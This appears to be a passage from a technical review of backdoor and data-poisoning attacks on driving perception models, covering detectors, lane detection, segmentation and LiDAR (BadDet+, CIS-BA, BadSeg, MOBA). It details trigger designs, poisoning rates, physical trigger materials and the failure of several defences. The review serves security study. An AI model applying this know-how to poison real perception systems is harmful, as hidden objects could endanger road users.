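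### BadDet+: from edited signs to photographed ones

Unlike DETOUR, BadDet+ includes a physical test. Dunnett and colleagues first asked why poisoned data often implants only a weak backdoor in a detector. In a disappearance attack, the triggered object becomes one background region among thousands, so it has little influence on training. Faster R-CNN and FCOS also match several overlapping predictions to each object, and the attack fails if even one prediction keeps the true class. DINO matches a single prediction to each object, which makes the true class easier to suppress.

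BadDet+ changes the training loss. It adds a penalty for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object and still gives a high score to the object's true class. The penalty is close to zero once that score is low, and it never applies to objects without a trigger. The detector learns to misclassify the object if the altered annotation gives it another class, and to miss the object if the annotation leaves it out. A contractor, a compromised cloud service or a supplier of pretrained weights could change the loss in this way.

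The researchers trained four detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, with a blue square digitally inserted on some of the signs. They then tested the detectors on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset, which an earlier team had collected for an attack called Morph and which contains photographs of signs with real triggers attached. The table shows the disappearance results in percent. In the last two columns, the attacker only deletes the bounding boxes of triggered signs and does not change the training loss.

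| Detector | Clean mAP, unpoisoned and BadDet+ | BadDet+, digital ASR | BadDet+, physical ASR | Deleted boxes, digital ASR | Deleted boxes, physical ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5 and 56.4 | 93.8 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 and 54.0 | 94.9 | 62.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| DINO | 59.3 and 53.2 | 97.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 70.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 and 57.2 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

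BadDet+ lost 13 to 34 points on the photographed signs, but every detector still missed more than half of them. The backdoor probably caused these misses, at least for Faster R-CNN. After the weaker attack, the same detector missed only 0.5% of the photographed signs with squares on them, so photographing a sign with a square on it was not enough to hide it. Dunnett and colleagues don't report how many photographs they used, so readers can't judge how precise the rates for photographed signs are.

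The results for Faster R-CNN and FCOS support the claim that poisoned data alone is unreliable. But on DINO, deleting boxes from the training labels hid 94% of signs in digital tests and 70% in physical ones, and the model's clean mAP was 56.3%, three points higher than with BadDet+. On COCO, the same method cut DINO's clean mAP from 50.4% to 38.0%, a loss any buyer would notice. Someone who trains a detector like DINO on outside data should still treat poisoned labels as a threat.

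The clean scores also qualify the claim that BadDet+ preserves normal performance. DINO lost about six points on both datasets.

Placing the squares at random points on the signs, in training and in the digital tests, lowered BadDet+'s digital ASR by 5 to 10 points. The physical ASR rose by 1 to 3 points on three detectors and fell by 8 on DINO. Random placement hurt the attacker who only deletes boxes much more, lowering that attacker's digital ASR from 59% to 28% on FCOS and from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5. A varied trigger is harder to learn, so an attacker without control of training may have to choose between a backdoor that is easy to implant and one that works in more positions.

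Misclassification seems to transfer better. BadDet+ made the detectors report the attacker's class on 68% to 90% of photographed signs, compared with 92% to 98% of edited ones. But the detectors also reported the correct class on 19% to 44% of the photographed signs, compared with 2% to 8% of the edited ones. The older attack from *BadDet* left duplicate boxes here too. On Faster R-CNN, it succeeded on 94% of photographed signs, but the detector also reported the correct class on 99% of them. On YOLOv5, however, the older attack outperformed BadDet+ on both measures, with a physical ASR of 82% against 68% and fewer remaining boxes with the correct class.

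The drop in ASR from digital to physical tests also depends on the training images. Morph adds photographs of real triggers to the training data, and its misclassification rate was higher on photographed signs than on edited ones for all four detectors. With FCOS, the rate was 60% on edited signs and 77% on photographed ones. A low digital ASR therefore does not mean that the physical ASR will be even lower.

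The trigger in BadDet+ is a plain square, which is simpler than an everyday object. Green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares worked about as well as blue in digital tests, so the exact colour seems to matter little. The physical results are averages over sets of photographs and don't show how success changes with distance or light, which a vehicle tester would need to know.

### CIS-BA: a relation between two objects

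The trigger in *CIS-BA* is an arrangement of two ordinary objects. The attacker chooses a relation that is common in the dataset, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, and defines it by the relative position of the two bounding boxes. A search of COCO's annotations found 1,779 matching images out of 118,287. The attacker then changes the labels in these images without altering any pixels. One version relabels the person under the umbrella as a "stop sign", and another deletes the person's box. The victim then trains the detector normally.

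Clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by less than one point on both YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. The researchers tested the backdoor on nine videos they filmed with a phone. Six videos varied the light from indoor lamps to strong sun, the distance from 1 to 17 m, and the viewing angle through a full circle. The average attack success rates (ASRs) were between 98.8% and 99.7%. In the other three videos, the umbrella moved relative to the person, and the averages were between 95% and 98%. The researchers measured success only on the videos, so there is no digital ASR for comparison.

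These are the highest physical rates of the three attacks, and the choice of trigger probably explains much of that. A detector has already learned to recognise people and umbrellas in varied light and from many angles, so the backdoor can build on that ability. The poisoned examples were also real photographs, whereas the BadDet+ detectors had to generalise from edited signs to photographed ones.

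The 17,000 frames are a small sample, because at 60 frames per second they make less than five minutes of film, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The three videos with a moving umbrella show only two people and two umbrellas. When the arrangement didn't meet the attacker's definition, the models still misbehaved in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and YOLOv8 did so in 11% of frames in one video. In most of those frames, the arrangement nearly met the definition. The detectors had learned only an approximate version of the attacker's rule for "person under umbrella".

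The main change for a defender is that the images contain nothing foreign. Searching for repeated patches won't reveal the trigger, and removing a suspicious object from the scene doesn't help if each object is harmless by itself. Some runtime checks paste pieces of other objects onto a detection and measure how its scores change. One of these, Detector Cleanse, flagged only 5 of 30 misclassified samples and 1 of 30 disappearances. The researchers suggest that the pasted pieces disrupt the relation between objects, which removes the trigger before the check can detect it. They also claim that the attack evades DJANGO, a tool that tries to reconstruct hidden triggers, but they argue this from DJANGO's assumptions and don't report a test.

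The labels are easier to check. Every poisoned image contains a visible labeling error, and a random sample of 100 training images has about a 78% chance of including at least one poisoned image. A reviewer who finds a person without a box should check other images with a similar arrangement, because the attacker altered every matching image and the errors form an obvious group.

A natural relation also appears in ordinary test data. If COCO's 5,000 validation images contain people under umbrellas as often as the training images do, about 75 of them activate the backdoor. These failures are not visible in the overall mAP, but a tester could find them by comparing how often the detector recognises a class alone and beside another common object. In the one video where the researchers varied the poisoning rate, the attack became reliable only when the relation appeared in at least 0.9% of the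 training images, so rare combinations would be poor triggers and the number of pairs to check is limited. Because the trigger is common, the backdoor is also dangerous without an attacker nearby, since anyone who opens an umbrella in the rain could activate it.

### Lane detection on closed roads

A similar drop appears in lane detection, where the model outputs lane lines as rows of points. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training images by using an image generator to add mud or a traffic cone and then altering the lane annotations. Their attacker knows which model the victim will use but does not change its training loss. When the aim was to shift the lanes sideways, generated cones succeeded on the LaneATT model at rates of 70% to 74%, depending on the light. With real cones at four closed-road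 sites, by day and by night, the rate was 57% on 100 images. Simulated rain, blur and occlusion lowered it further, to between 45% and 49%. These rates count lane points that land close to the attacker's shifted line, so they aren't comparable with the share of missed signs in BadDet+. Liao and colleagues scored one model's output on single images, so their results don't show whether a car that tracks lanes over many frames would follow the false line.

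## BadSeg: backdoors in models that label every pixel

A segmentation model gives every pixel a class, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to change the class of thousands of neighbouring pixels while leaving the road, the pavement and the other vehicles correct. *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why segmentation models are harder to attack than classifiers. Segmentation models combine features from several scales and from a wide area of the image, so a small patch has less influence. They also learn which classes usually appear together, which makes it harder to teach them false labels that break these patterns.

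Segmentation does give the attacker one advantage over detection. Changing a car's label in a mask gives the model a false label at every pixel of the car, and each of those pixels contributes to training, whereas deleting a box often has little influence on a detector's training.

Papers on these attacks usually report three figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of victim pixels that the model labels as the attacker intended. The other two figures use mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures overlap in pixels instead of boxes and averages it over the classes. Clean mIoU is computed on images without triggers. The second mIoU is computed on triggered images, excluding the victim pixels, and shows whether the model still labels the rest of the scene correctly.

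### From relabelled people to a trigger across the street

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) first copied the attack on classifiers by giving every poisoned image the same annotation, taken from one road scene. The trigger then made the model output that annotation for any image. They also tried a subtler version that relabelled only chosen objects, such as changing pixels of people to "palm" while all other pixels kept their correct class.

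They trained three models on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and poisoned nearly 20% of the images. When the trigger was a black line across the top of the image, the ASR was 78% to 83%, and clean mIoU was no lower than for unpoisoned models. In another version, the trigger was any wall in the scene. They left the pixels unchanged and only falsified labels in every image that contained both a person and a wall. The ASR was 72% to 76%.

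*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* places the trigger away from the object it affects, because an attacker on a street can't draw a line across a car's camera image and may not be able to put a sticker on the car they want to hide. Its main driving test used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities. A small cartoon picture on a wall, road or pavement made the model label cars as road. With the DeepLabV3 model, poisoning 5% of the images gave an ASR of 62%, and poisoning 20% gave 93%. Clean mIoU stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned model's 73.6%.

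### How context carries a distant trigger

A picture on a wall can change how a segmentation model labels a nearby car because the model does not classify each pixel from its colour alone. A grey pixel may belong to a road, a wall or a van, so the network also uses the surrounding pixels. DeepLabV3 does this with filters that skip positions. An ordinary 3 by 3 filter spans three positions along each axis. If its samples are r positions apart, it spans 2r + 1 positions, or 25 when r = 12, and still has only nine weights. The network runs several such filters in parallel and combines their results, so the features it computes for a car also contain information about the wall next to it. Training on the poisoned images strengthens the connections that carry information from the trigger to the car's pixels.

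How far the effect reaches depends on the poisoned examples. *Influencer* compared three ways of poisoning 5% of the images, then tested triggers at increasing distances from the nearest car in images 1,024 pixels wide. Each cell gives the ASR in percent.

| Poisoned training images | 0–60 pixels | 60–90 pixels | 90–120 pixels | 120–150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at a random place off the car | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
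| Trigger as close to the car as possible | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| Trigger at a random place, plus random false labels on some other pixels | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

When the trigger was kept close in training, the model learned a link that weakened with distance, much as the fixed corner patch in the DETOUR experiments worked only near its corner. The researchers attribute the third result to the random labels, which push the model to use more of the image because it can't predict them from local appearance. Abbasi and colleagues consider that rationale unexplained. An appendix to the *Influencer* paper gives lower figures for the same test, from 90% down to 84%, and repeats the same row for a poisoning rate of 10%, so one of the entries is probably a mistake. The three methods rank in the same order at long range in both versions.

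This is also the only one of the four segmentation studies discussed here with a physical test. The researchers printed the picture on a sheet 84 cm square, placed it on roads, trees and other surfaces, and took 265 frames from their videos. Models trained with 10% of the images poisoned reached ASRs of 60%, 64% and 64% for the three methods, in the order of the table. The digital rates were 72%, 87% and 95%, so the method that did best on stored images lost about 31 points. The test shows that a printed trigger can work from beside the road, but the rates are rough. The reference labels came from an unpoisoned model's predictions rather than from people, and the paper doesn't report how often an unpoisoned model mistook the same cars for road when the sheet was in view.

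*ConSeg* uses context in the labels as well. If an attacker relabels a cyclist as road, the surroundings still look like those of a cyclist, which conflicts with what the model has learned about roads. Abbasi and colleagues therefore labelled a few pixels inside the relabelled region as the classes that most often appear with the target class, such as pavement and car for road. Their trigger is an ordinary object, such as a motorcycle cut from an image in the dataset and correctly labelled in its new place.

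With 10% of the images poisoned, the ASR was between 94% and 100% on six models and two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. Abbasi and colleagues report an average gain across all their tests of 15.6 points over the 2021 attack and about 4 points over the Influencer attack. Nearly all of the gain over the Influencer attack comes from BDD100K, where *ConSeg* averaged 98% and the Influencer attack 88%. On Cityscapes, the Influencer attack was slightly ahead. The trigger in *ConSeg* was a motorcycle, and other motorcycles, including some from a different dataset, worked as well as the one used in training.

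The argument about context is weaker because the researchers did not try adding pixels from unrelated classes. They only compared training with and without the extra pixels, and random labels had already helped the Influencer attack. They also shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, and their poisoned models had a clean mIoU of only 37% to 46% on Cityscapes, compared with about 73% in the *Influencer* experiments. The results may therefore not carry over to a model good enough for a vehicle.

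### Six attacks on a street scene

Most of this earlier work made models label objects as background. Zhang and colleagues describe a wider range of attacks and a common method for them, called BadSeg. Four coarse-grained attacks cover the possible exchanges between objects and "stuff", such as road or sky. Two fine-grained attacks restrict when or where the change happens. All six are dirty-label attacks because the attacker edits both images and labels.

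The table gives the ASR in percent on BDD100K. The coarse-grained rates in the third column span three convolutional models (ConvNeXt-T, PSPNet and DeepLabV3), and the fine-grained ones come from ConvNeXt-T alone. The main results appear to come from poisoning 20% of the training images, because they match the 20% column in a separate test of poisoning rates.

| Attack | Example in a street scene | ASR, 20% of images poisoned | ASR, 5% of images poisoned |
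|---|---|---|---|
| Object-to-object | Cars become people | 90.9–93.7 | 89.4 |
| Object-to-background | Cars become road | 91.0–94.3 | 87.9 |
| Background-to-object | Empty road becomes a car | 95.9–98.4 | 93.5 |
| Background-to-background | Pavement becomes road | 90.5–93.2 | 90.0 |
| Instance-level | Only the car with the trigger becomes road | 90.8 | 85.3 |
| Conditional | A car becomes road only if it is red and has the trigger | 92.0 | 86.2 |

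Making an object appear was the easiest attack, as in *BadDet*. If the researchers used the usual 7,000 training images of BDD100K, a 5% poisoning rate means altering 350 images and their masks, and 20% means 1,400. A supplier of a whole dataset could alter that many, unlike someone who contributes a few recordings.

The fine-grained attacks are the hardest to notice in use, since most cars in the picture remain correctly labelled. The evidence that they are selective is uneven. In the instance-level test, mIoU outside the victim car was 64.2% on triggered images and 64.6% on clean ones. If cars normally have an intersection over union of 90%, losing all the other cars would lower the mean over 19 classes by 90/19, or about 4.7 points. The trigger therefore clearly spared most of them, but it could still have erased one in ten without visibly changing the score. Zhang and colleagues do not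 report how often the conditional attack also made triggered cars of other colours disappear, which would show whether the model had learned the condition.

### Choosing the trigger and the false labels together

The BadSeg attacker doesn't know the victim's model, so they train a surrogate on similar data. They use it to compare triggers that differ in appearance, size, position and number, according to how easily the surrogate learns the false labels paired with them. They also use it to find classes that the network already represents in similar ways, by averaging the internal features of each class and measuring the distances between these averages. Car and pavement are both close to road, while riders and trains are far from most other classes. Zhang and colleagues prefer nearby pairs because the network can be made to confuse them more easily. Surrogates with three different architectures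 led to similar choices, so keeping a model's design secret offers little protection.

The separate tests support this careful selection less than Zhang and colleagues claim. Changing the trigger's shape altered the ASR by less than three points. With cars as the victim, all eleven background classes tested worked as the target, with rates from 91% to 94%, including 92% for sky. The choice of victim mattered far more. With road as the target, the ASR was 94% for cars, 80% for bicycles, 79% for buses, 75% for people, 73% for trucks, about 41% for both riders and motorcycles, and 1% for trains. The researchers attribute the result for trains to their rarity in the dataset. The figure for people is probably the most important for road safety, and it is 19 points below the figure for cars.

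When the attack aimed to hide a car, the ASR fell from 94% with the trigger at the centre of the car to 89% at a random point on it and 70% at a random point outside it. When the attack aimed to make the model label cars as people, the ASR stayed above 90% in all three cases. Large regions needed several triggers. One trigger made the model label only 49% of the pavement's pixels as road, while five raised this to 93%.

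Zhang and colleagues reran the Influencer attack on ConvNeXt-T and measured an ASR of 83%, against 94% for BadSeg. But the Influencer trigger stays off the car, and BadSeg reached only 70% with its trigger off the car. They measured 18% for the 2021 black-line attack, which had reached about 80% in its own paper and 35% when the *Influencer* researchers tried it on Cityscapes with fewer poisoned images. An attack's ASR evidently depends a great deal on the dataset and on who runs the experiment.

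### Clean accuracy, transformers and SAM

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BadSeg largely preserves normal performance. This is true of ConvNeXt-T, whose clean mIoU was 62.6% to 63.1% after the coarse-grained attacks and 63.2% without poisoning. DeepLabV3 lost two to three points, and PSPNet fell from 58.9% to between 49% and 51% in three of the four attacks. Differences of about a point mean little, since some poisoned ConvNeXt-T models scored higher than the unpoisoned one.

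The paper also lists Cityscapes as a test dataset but reports only the accuracy of unpoisoned models on it, so all the attack results on driving scenes come from BDD100K.

Three transformer-based models (ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-T) were about as vulnerable. The ASR was 90% to 98% for the coarse-grained attacks and 89% to 92% for the fine-grained ones. Clean mIoU was 62% to 65%, but Zhang and colleagues list no unpoisoned transformer for comparison. Swin-T had the highest ASR in every attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its attention to small windows preserves a small trigger, while ViT-B and DeiT-S compare all parts of the image and may dilute it. In the *Influencer* experiments, however, the transformer SegFormer learned the backdoor more easily than the convolutional models. With 1% of the images poisoned and the trigger close to the car, its ASR was 63%, against 28% for DeepLabV3.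 *Influencer* attributes this to SegFormer's use of global context. Both explanations could be right, because a trigger away from the car depends more on context than a trigger on the car does.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the object at a point or box marked by the user, without naming the object's class. An attacker can't swap class labels in such a model, so Zhang and colleagues altered the masks. On a small version of SAM 2, the ASR was 91% for distorting a mask, 91% for erasing it and 92% for adding one where no object existed. The images showed vessels and materials in chemistry laboratories, not streets. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for these models or explain when a distorted mask counts as a success, so the result mainly shows that poisoning can affect this type of model.

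### Six defences built for classifiers

Zhang and colleagues adapted six defences from image classification and tested them on all six attacks.

Fine-tuning, which is meant to overwrite the backdoor through further training on clean data, had the largest effect. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set changed the ASR little, but 10% lowered it from 91–98% to 49–58%. The ASR was still falling at 10%, the largest amount the researchers tried. They think the backdoor persists because its features are entangled with those the model needs for ordinary pixels. Fine-tuning results for other attacks vary widely. Using 10% clean data cut the ASR of the simplest Influencer attack from 93% to 8%, but the ASR in *ConSeg* stayed above 80% even with 20%.

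Pruning removes channels that clean images rarely activate, on the assumption that the backdoor occupies them. Removing up to 10% of the channels in the last layer changed the ASR by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trigger's features are spread over many channels and positions. *Influencer* reports that pruning slightly more, 30 of 256 channels, lowered clean mIoU from about 73% to around 60%, while the ASR remained above 84%.

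Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses the training loss to identify poisoned images, then retrains the model on the rest. In these datasets, the losses for poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily, probably because most pixels in a poisoned image still have correct labels. After retraining, the ASR was 78% to 91%, and clean mIoU had fallen to between 52% and 59%.

The other three defences try to detect triggered images while the model is in use. Their results are AUC scores, which give the probability that a defence ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

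STRIP disturbs the input and measures how uncertain the predictions become, on the assumption that a triggered image will keep its forced answer and its predictions will stay unusually certain. Its AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The assumption is that a triggered image will withstand some of them much better than others. At its most sensitive setting, TeCo had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.61 and caught at most 38% of the triggered images. Beatrix checks whether correlations between the model's internal features are abnormal compared with other images of the same class. A street scene has no single class, so the researchers grouped images by the class that covered the largest area, often road, and the AUC stayed near 0.5. When they grouped them by car instead, it rose to 0.66 for the attack that turns pavement into road and barely changed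 for the other attacks.

All three adaptations reduce a whole street scene to one score, which hides a local change. Suppose a car covers 3% of the image and the trigger halves the uncertainty of its pixels. If uncertainty was uniform across the image before, the average falls by only 1.5%, far less than the ordinary difference between two street scenes. The tests show that these versions fail, but a version that scores each region separately might still work.

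Abbasi and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a seventh check, a classifier trained to spot the unusual frequencies that artificial patterns often contain. It recognised images from the older Influencer attack with an average AUC of 0.97, but scored only 0.55 on *ConSeg*, whose trigger is a real object. BadSeg's triggers are simple drawn shapes, so this check might work on them, though Zhang and colleagues did not try it. Abbasi and colleagues also propose comparing how a model segments the same class in different surroundings. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could do this by looking for people or cars that vanish only near a certain kind of object.

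Checking the masks could reveal the poisoning earlier. Zhang and colleagues report that their altered images look almost identical to the originals, but they did not measure how noticeable the changes to the labels are. A reviewer who lays the mask over the image can easily see a car labeled as road. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a random sample of 100 masks has a 99% chance of including at least one altered mask. The instance-level attack would take more care to find, because only one car in the image has the wrong label.

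### Printed triggers and LiDAR segmentation

Zhang and colleagues describe how someone might fix a printed shape to a parked car or lay it on the road, but they inserted every BadSeg trigger digitally and ran no physical test. The digital shapes are partly transparent. A paper sticker would cover the surface beneath it, and its appearance would change with the light, so the reported rates don't indicate how well a sticker would work. The 60% to 64% from the *Influencer* videos is a better guide to physical performance, although it comes from a different trigger and dataset.

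Segmentation models for LiDAR assign a class to every point instead of every pixel, so an attacker could in principle relabel points in the same way. A brief search found no published backdoor attack on such a model, though one may exist. The survey by Kim and Kaur covers backdoors in models that classify single point clouds, in LiDAR detectors and in fusion models, but it mentions LiDAR segmentation only as something an attacker might want to steal. The camera results may not apply to LiDAR, because a printed shape that stands out in an image may leave no trace in LiDAR distance measurements.

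## MOBA: a reflective trigger tested with a real LiDAR

To activate a backdoor in a LiDAR detector, an attacker has to change the points' positions or their recorded reflection strength. The first attacks added points. MOBA, published in November 2025, also uses reflection strength. Its designers tested it on new LiDAR recordings of a car carrying the trigger.

### Attacks on single objects

In 2021 two groups published backdoors for point-cloud classifiers, and each called its attack the first. A point-cloud classifier receives the points of one isolated object and returns one label. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) added a small cluster of points next to the object and changed the object's label. Their example is a pedestrian carrying a ball, whom the classifier mistakes for a car. They chose the cluster's position with a surrogate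 model and matched its density to the object's, because cleaning filters remove isolated points. The ASR was at least 87%. The cluster's position mattered much more than its shape, which helps an attacker because a real object never returns exactly the same points twice.

In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested two triggers, a small sphere and a slight rotation of the whole object. With 5% of the training objects poisoned, both had an ASR above 93%. A version of the attack that left the labels correct succeeded in 47% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

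The rotation trigger depends on the training objects all facing the same way, as they do in collections of computer-generated shapes, but road users face in every direction. In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) repeated both attacks on objects from KITTI, a driving dataset with camera images and LiDAR scans. The rotation trigger's ASR ranged from 63% to 92%, and the sphere's ranged from 93% to almost 100%.

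These classifiers also gave the attacker more points to work with than a street scan may provide. In *PointBA*, every object had 1,024 points, and the trigger could use up to 5% of them, or 51 points. A detector receives only the points that the scanner returns, and a distant car may have fewer than 51 in total.

### Large objects on the roof

In 2022 Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (not the BadSeg group) extended the attack to whole scenes in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The attacker contributes scans to a company's training set. In some of them, a car has a large object on its roof and no box in the annotations, so the detector learns to miss cars that carry the object. The object goes on the roof because other traffic rarely blocks the LiDAR's view there. The attacker knows the design of the victim's model and trains a surrogate to find the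 position on the roof where the object changes the model's internal features most.

The researchers tested the attack on PIXOR, a detector that uses a bird's-eye view of the scene. They trained it on 3,187 clean KITTI scans and about 520 poisoned ones, which made up 14% of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of vehicles that the detector missed in 100 test scans with a simulated sphere on each vehicle's roof.

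| Radius of the sphere | ASR, chosen position | ASR, random position | Loss of recall on clean scans, chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 71% | 53% | 2% |
| 0.3 m | 85% | 60% | 1% |
| 0.4 m | 92% | 74% | 7% |

A larger sphere and a well-chosen position made the attack more effective, though the largest sphere also reduced recall on clean scans the most. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a real LiDAR and report that the success rate remained high, so MOBA was not the first LiDAR backdoor with a physical test.

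They acknowledge that a car without a box is easy to spot in a training scan. In a second version, the attacker leaves every real vehicle's box in place and adds fake vehicles, which are clusters of points that look like clutter to a person but resemble a vehicle to the model. These clusters carry the trigger and have no box. Since they aren't vehicles, the annotations are correct, which makes this a clean-label attack. Parsons and Li later pursued the same goal by other means.

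BadLiDet followed in 2023. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), which presents a competing attack, says BadLiDet used hand-made, unoptimised clusters of points that returned too few points to work reliably at different angles and distances.

### Why early triggers were large

A LiDAR sends out its beams at fixed angles, so they spread apart with distance. If neighbouring beams are separated by angles a horizontally and b vertically (in radians), the gaps between them at distance d are d × a and d × b. A flat target of width w and height h that faces the scanner returns about wh/(d²ab) points, so doubling the distance cuts the number of points to a quarter.

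The next table applies this formula to an example scanner with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. For the spheres, the area is that of the disc visible from the scanner.

| Object | Points at 10 m | Points at 20 m | Points at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plate the size of an A4 sheet | 25 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Sphere, radius 0.2 m | 52 | 13 | 3 |
| Sphere, radius 0.4 m | 206 | 52 | 13 |

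Doubling the sphere's radius makes up for doubling the distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explains their results, because more points make the trigger's shape easier to learn. Chaturvedi and colleagues also observe in *BadFusion* that earlier attackers used large triggers so they would be visible in sparse LiDAR data.

People notice a ball 80 cm wide on the roof of a car, which is a drawback for the attacker. But a small trigger that works only at close range is less dangerous, since an approaching vehicle will usually have detected the car from farther away.

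### Intensity as a trigger

An attacker can make a few points distinctive by changing their intensity, which many detectors receive as a fourth number for each point, alongside the three coordinates. Ning and colleagues showed in 2024 that shifting the intensity of some of an object's points by a fixed amount can act as a trigger, even when every position is unchanged. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR on KITTI objects was between 98% and 99.5% for six classifiers. The attack adds no stray points for filters to remove. However, Ning and colleagues edited stored numbers, and an attacker on a road has to produce the change with a real surface.

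How much light returns depends on whether the surface reflects like a mirror (specular reflection) or scatters light in many directions (diffuse reflection). A LiDAR's laser and detector sit close together, so it records only light that comes back almost exactly the way it went out. A mirror facing the scanner returns a strong signal. If the mirror is tilted by 5 degrees, the reflected beam leaves at 10 degrees to the incoming one, and from 20 m away it misses the scanner by about 3.5 m. A matte surface returns less light than a mirror facing the scanner, but tilting it reduces the signal much less. For an ideal matte surface, the returned light falls with the cosine of the tilt, so at 60 degrees it is still half as strong as when the surface faces the scanner.

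Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore looked for a surface with strong diffuse reflection. They scored several materials at 905 nanometres, an infrared wavelength common in automotive LiDARs, and gave diffuse reflection four times the weight of specular reflection. A coating with titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many household paints, scored highest.

The white coating had the best score and also did best in the physical tests, but the other materials didn't follow the order of their scores. The score ranked aluminium second, copper third and paper last. The measured ASR was 96% for the white coating, 78% for copper, 46% to 51% for three kinds of printed paper and 37% for aluminium. The two metals had nearly equal scores, so the score can't explain the 41-point gap in their ASR.

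The researchers also argue that the coating would keep working in rain because it repels water. They support this with a formula that assumes almost no water stays on the surface, and they report no separate results for wet or dirty triggers. Titanium dioxide by itself is better known for making water spread out in sunlight than for repelling it, which is why manufacturers use it on self-cleaning glass. The paint's other ingredients also affect how a painted surface behaves.

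### How MOBA simulates the trigger

MOBA is a dirty-label attack on public datasets. The attacker inserts a simulated trigger into some scans, changes the labels of the cars that carry it and publishes the result. To change a label, the attacker either deletes the car's box or makes it much smaller or larger than the car, which the researchers call a resizing attack. Unlike the attacker in the 2022 study, this one doesn't need to know the victim's model, but does need to know the LiDAR's wavelength.

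The real trigger is a flat plate about the size of an A4 sheet that looks like an ordinary car sticker. It goes on the rear window, where it adds a patch of points to an area that normally returns few. Kim and Kaur explain that when a beam never returns, for instance because it passed through a transparent material, a LiDAR treats its path as empty space.

The detector learns the backdoor from the simulated trigger but later has to respond to the real one. If the simulated points are too dense or have the wrong intensity, the detector learns a pattern that the real plate never produces. MOBA makes the numbers of rows and columns of points inversely proportional to distance, so the total number of points falls with the square of the distance, as described above. It also sets a minimum for both, so at long range the simulated plate can have more points than a real one would return.

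To calculate intensity, the researchers start with the Oren-Nayar model, a standard description of how rough matte surfaces scatter light. The model requires the directions of the incoming and reflected light, but a stored scan doesn't directly provide these for a plate that wasn't in the scene. The researchers therefore average over all these directions, so the intensity depends only on the material's reflectance and roughness.

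In a LiDAR, light returns along its original path, so the sideways direction of the reflected light is fixed. In this average, the researchers instead let that direction vary over a full circle, as if the detector could be anywhere around the surface. The Oren-Nayar model predicts that a rough surface reflects most strongly in the LiDAR's fixed direction, so the formula underestimates the average return. How much this matters depends on how closely the simulated intensity has to match the real one, which the researchers tested.

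### Results on newly recorded scans

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the detectors on KITTI's 3,712 training frames, 15% of which (about 557) they poisoned. They then recorded about 500 samples outdoors using a LiDAR mounted above a camera, with the trigger on a vehicle at different positions and distances, and annotated them by hand. Because all the training data came from KITTI, the test changed both the trigger, from simulated to real, and the sensor.

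The table gives the ASR in percent for the resizing attack on the new recordings. The middle columns show the ASR when the researchers removed one part of the simulation, and the last two show it for their versions of the earlier attacks.

| Detector | MOBA | Without simulated intensity | Without distance scaling | Zhang and colleagues, adapted | BadLiDet, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.87 | 84.35 | 79.59 | 43.28 | 49.72 |
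| SECOND | 94.00 | 57.14 | 79.59 | 34.29 | 40.17 |
| PointPillars | 90.23 | 53.06 | 85.68 | 39.51 | 46.17 |

In the paper's table, removing the simulated intensity lowered the ASR by about 10 points on VoxelNet but 37 on SECOND and PointPillars. Removing the distance scaling lowered it by about 14 points on VoxelNet and SECOND and less than 5 on PointPillars. These drops vary more than the 10 to 15 points given in the paper's text for removing either part. Intensity clearly matters to some detectors, but the trigger still worked in more than half the cases without it, so the patch of points on the window must account for part of the effect.

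Brightness alone is probably not enough. Number plates and tail-light reflectors often return more light than white paint does, so bright points on the back of a car are normal, but a flat, bright patch on the window is unusual.

The researchers also compared four ways of setting the intensity on MVX-Net, a camera-LiDAR fusion model. The full attack reached 96%, random values reached 92%, no intensity reached 82% and a fixed value of 0.5 reached 80%. As the formula is written, MOBA's own method also gives every point of the plate the same value, though not 0.5. The comparison shows that a poorly chosen constant works less well, but not that the attacker needs a reflectance model, since random values did almost as well. Random values may have worked well because they stop the detector from relying on any single intensity, just as varying the mug's position helped in DETOUR.

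The two LiDARs may also differ in how they report intensity, because manufacturers scale it in different ways. The conference version of *MOBA* identifies the new scanner as an Ouster, while KITTI was recorded with a Velodyne. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the two scales, so a reader can't tell how closely the simulated value agreed with what the detector received from the real plate.

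### An unclear measure of success

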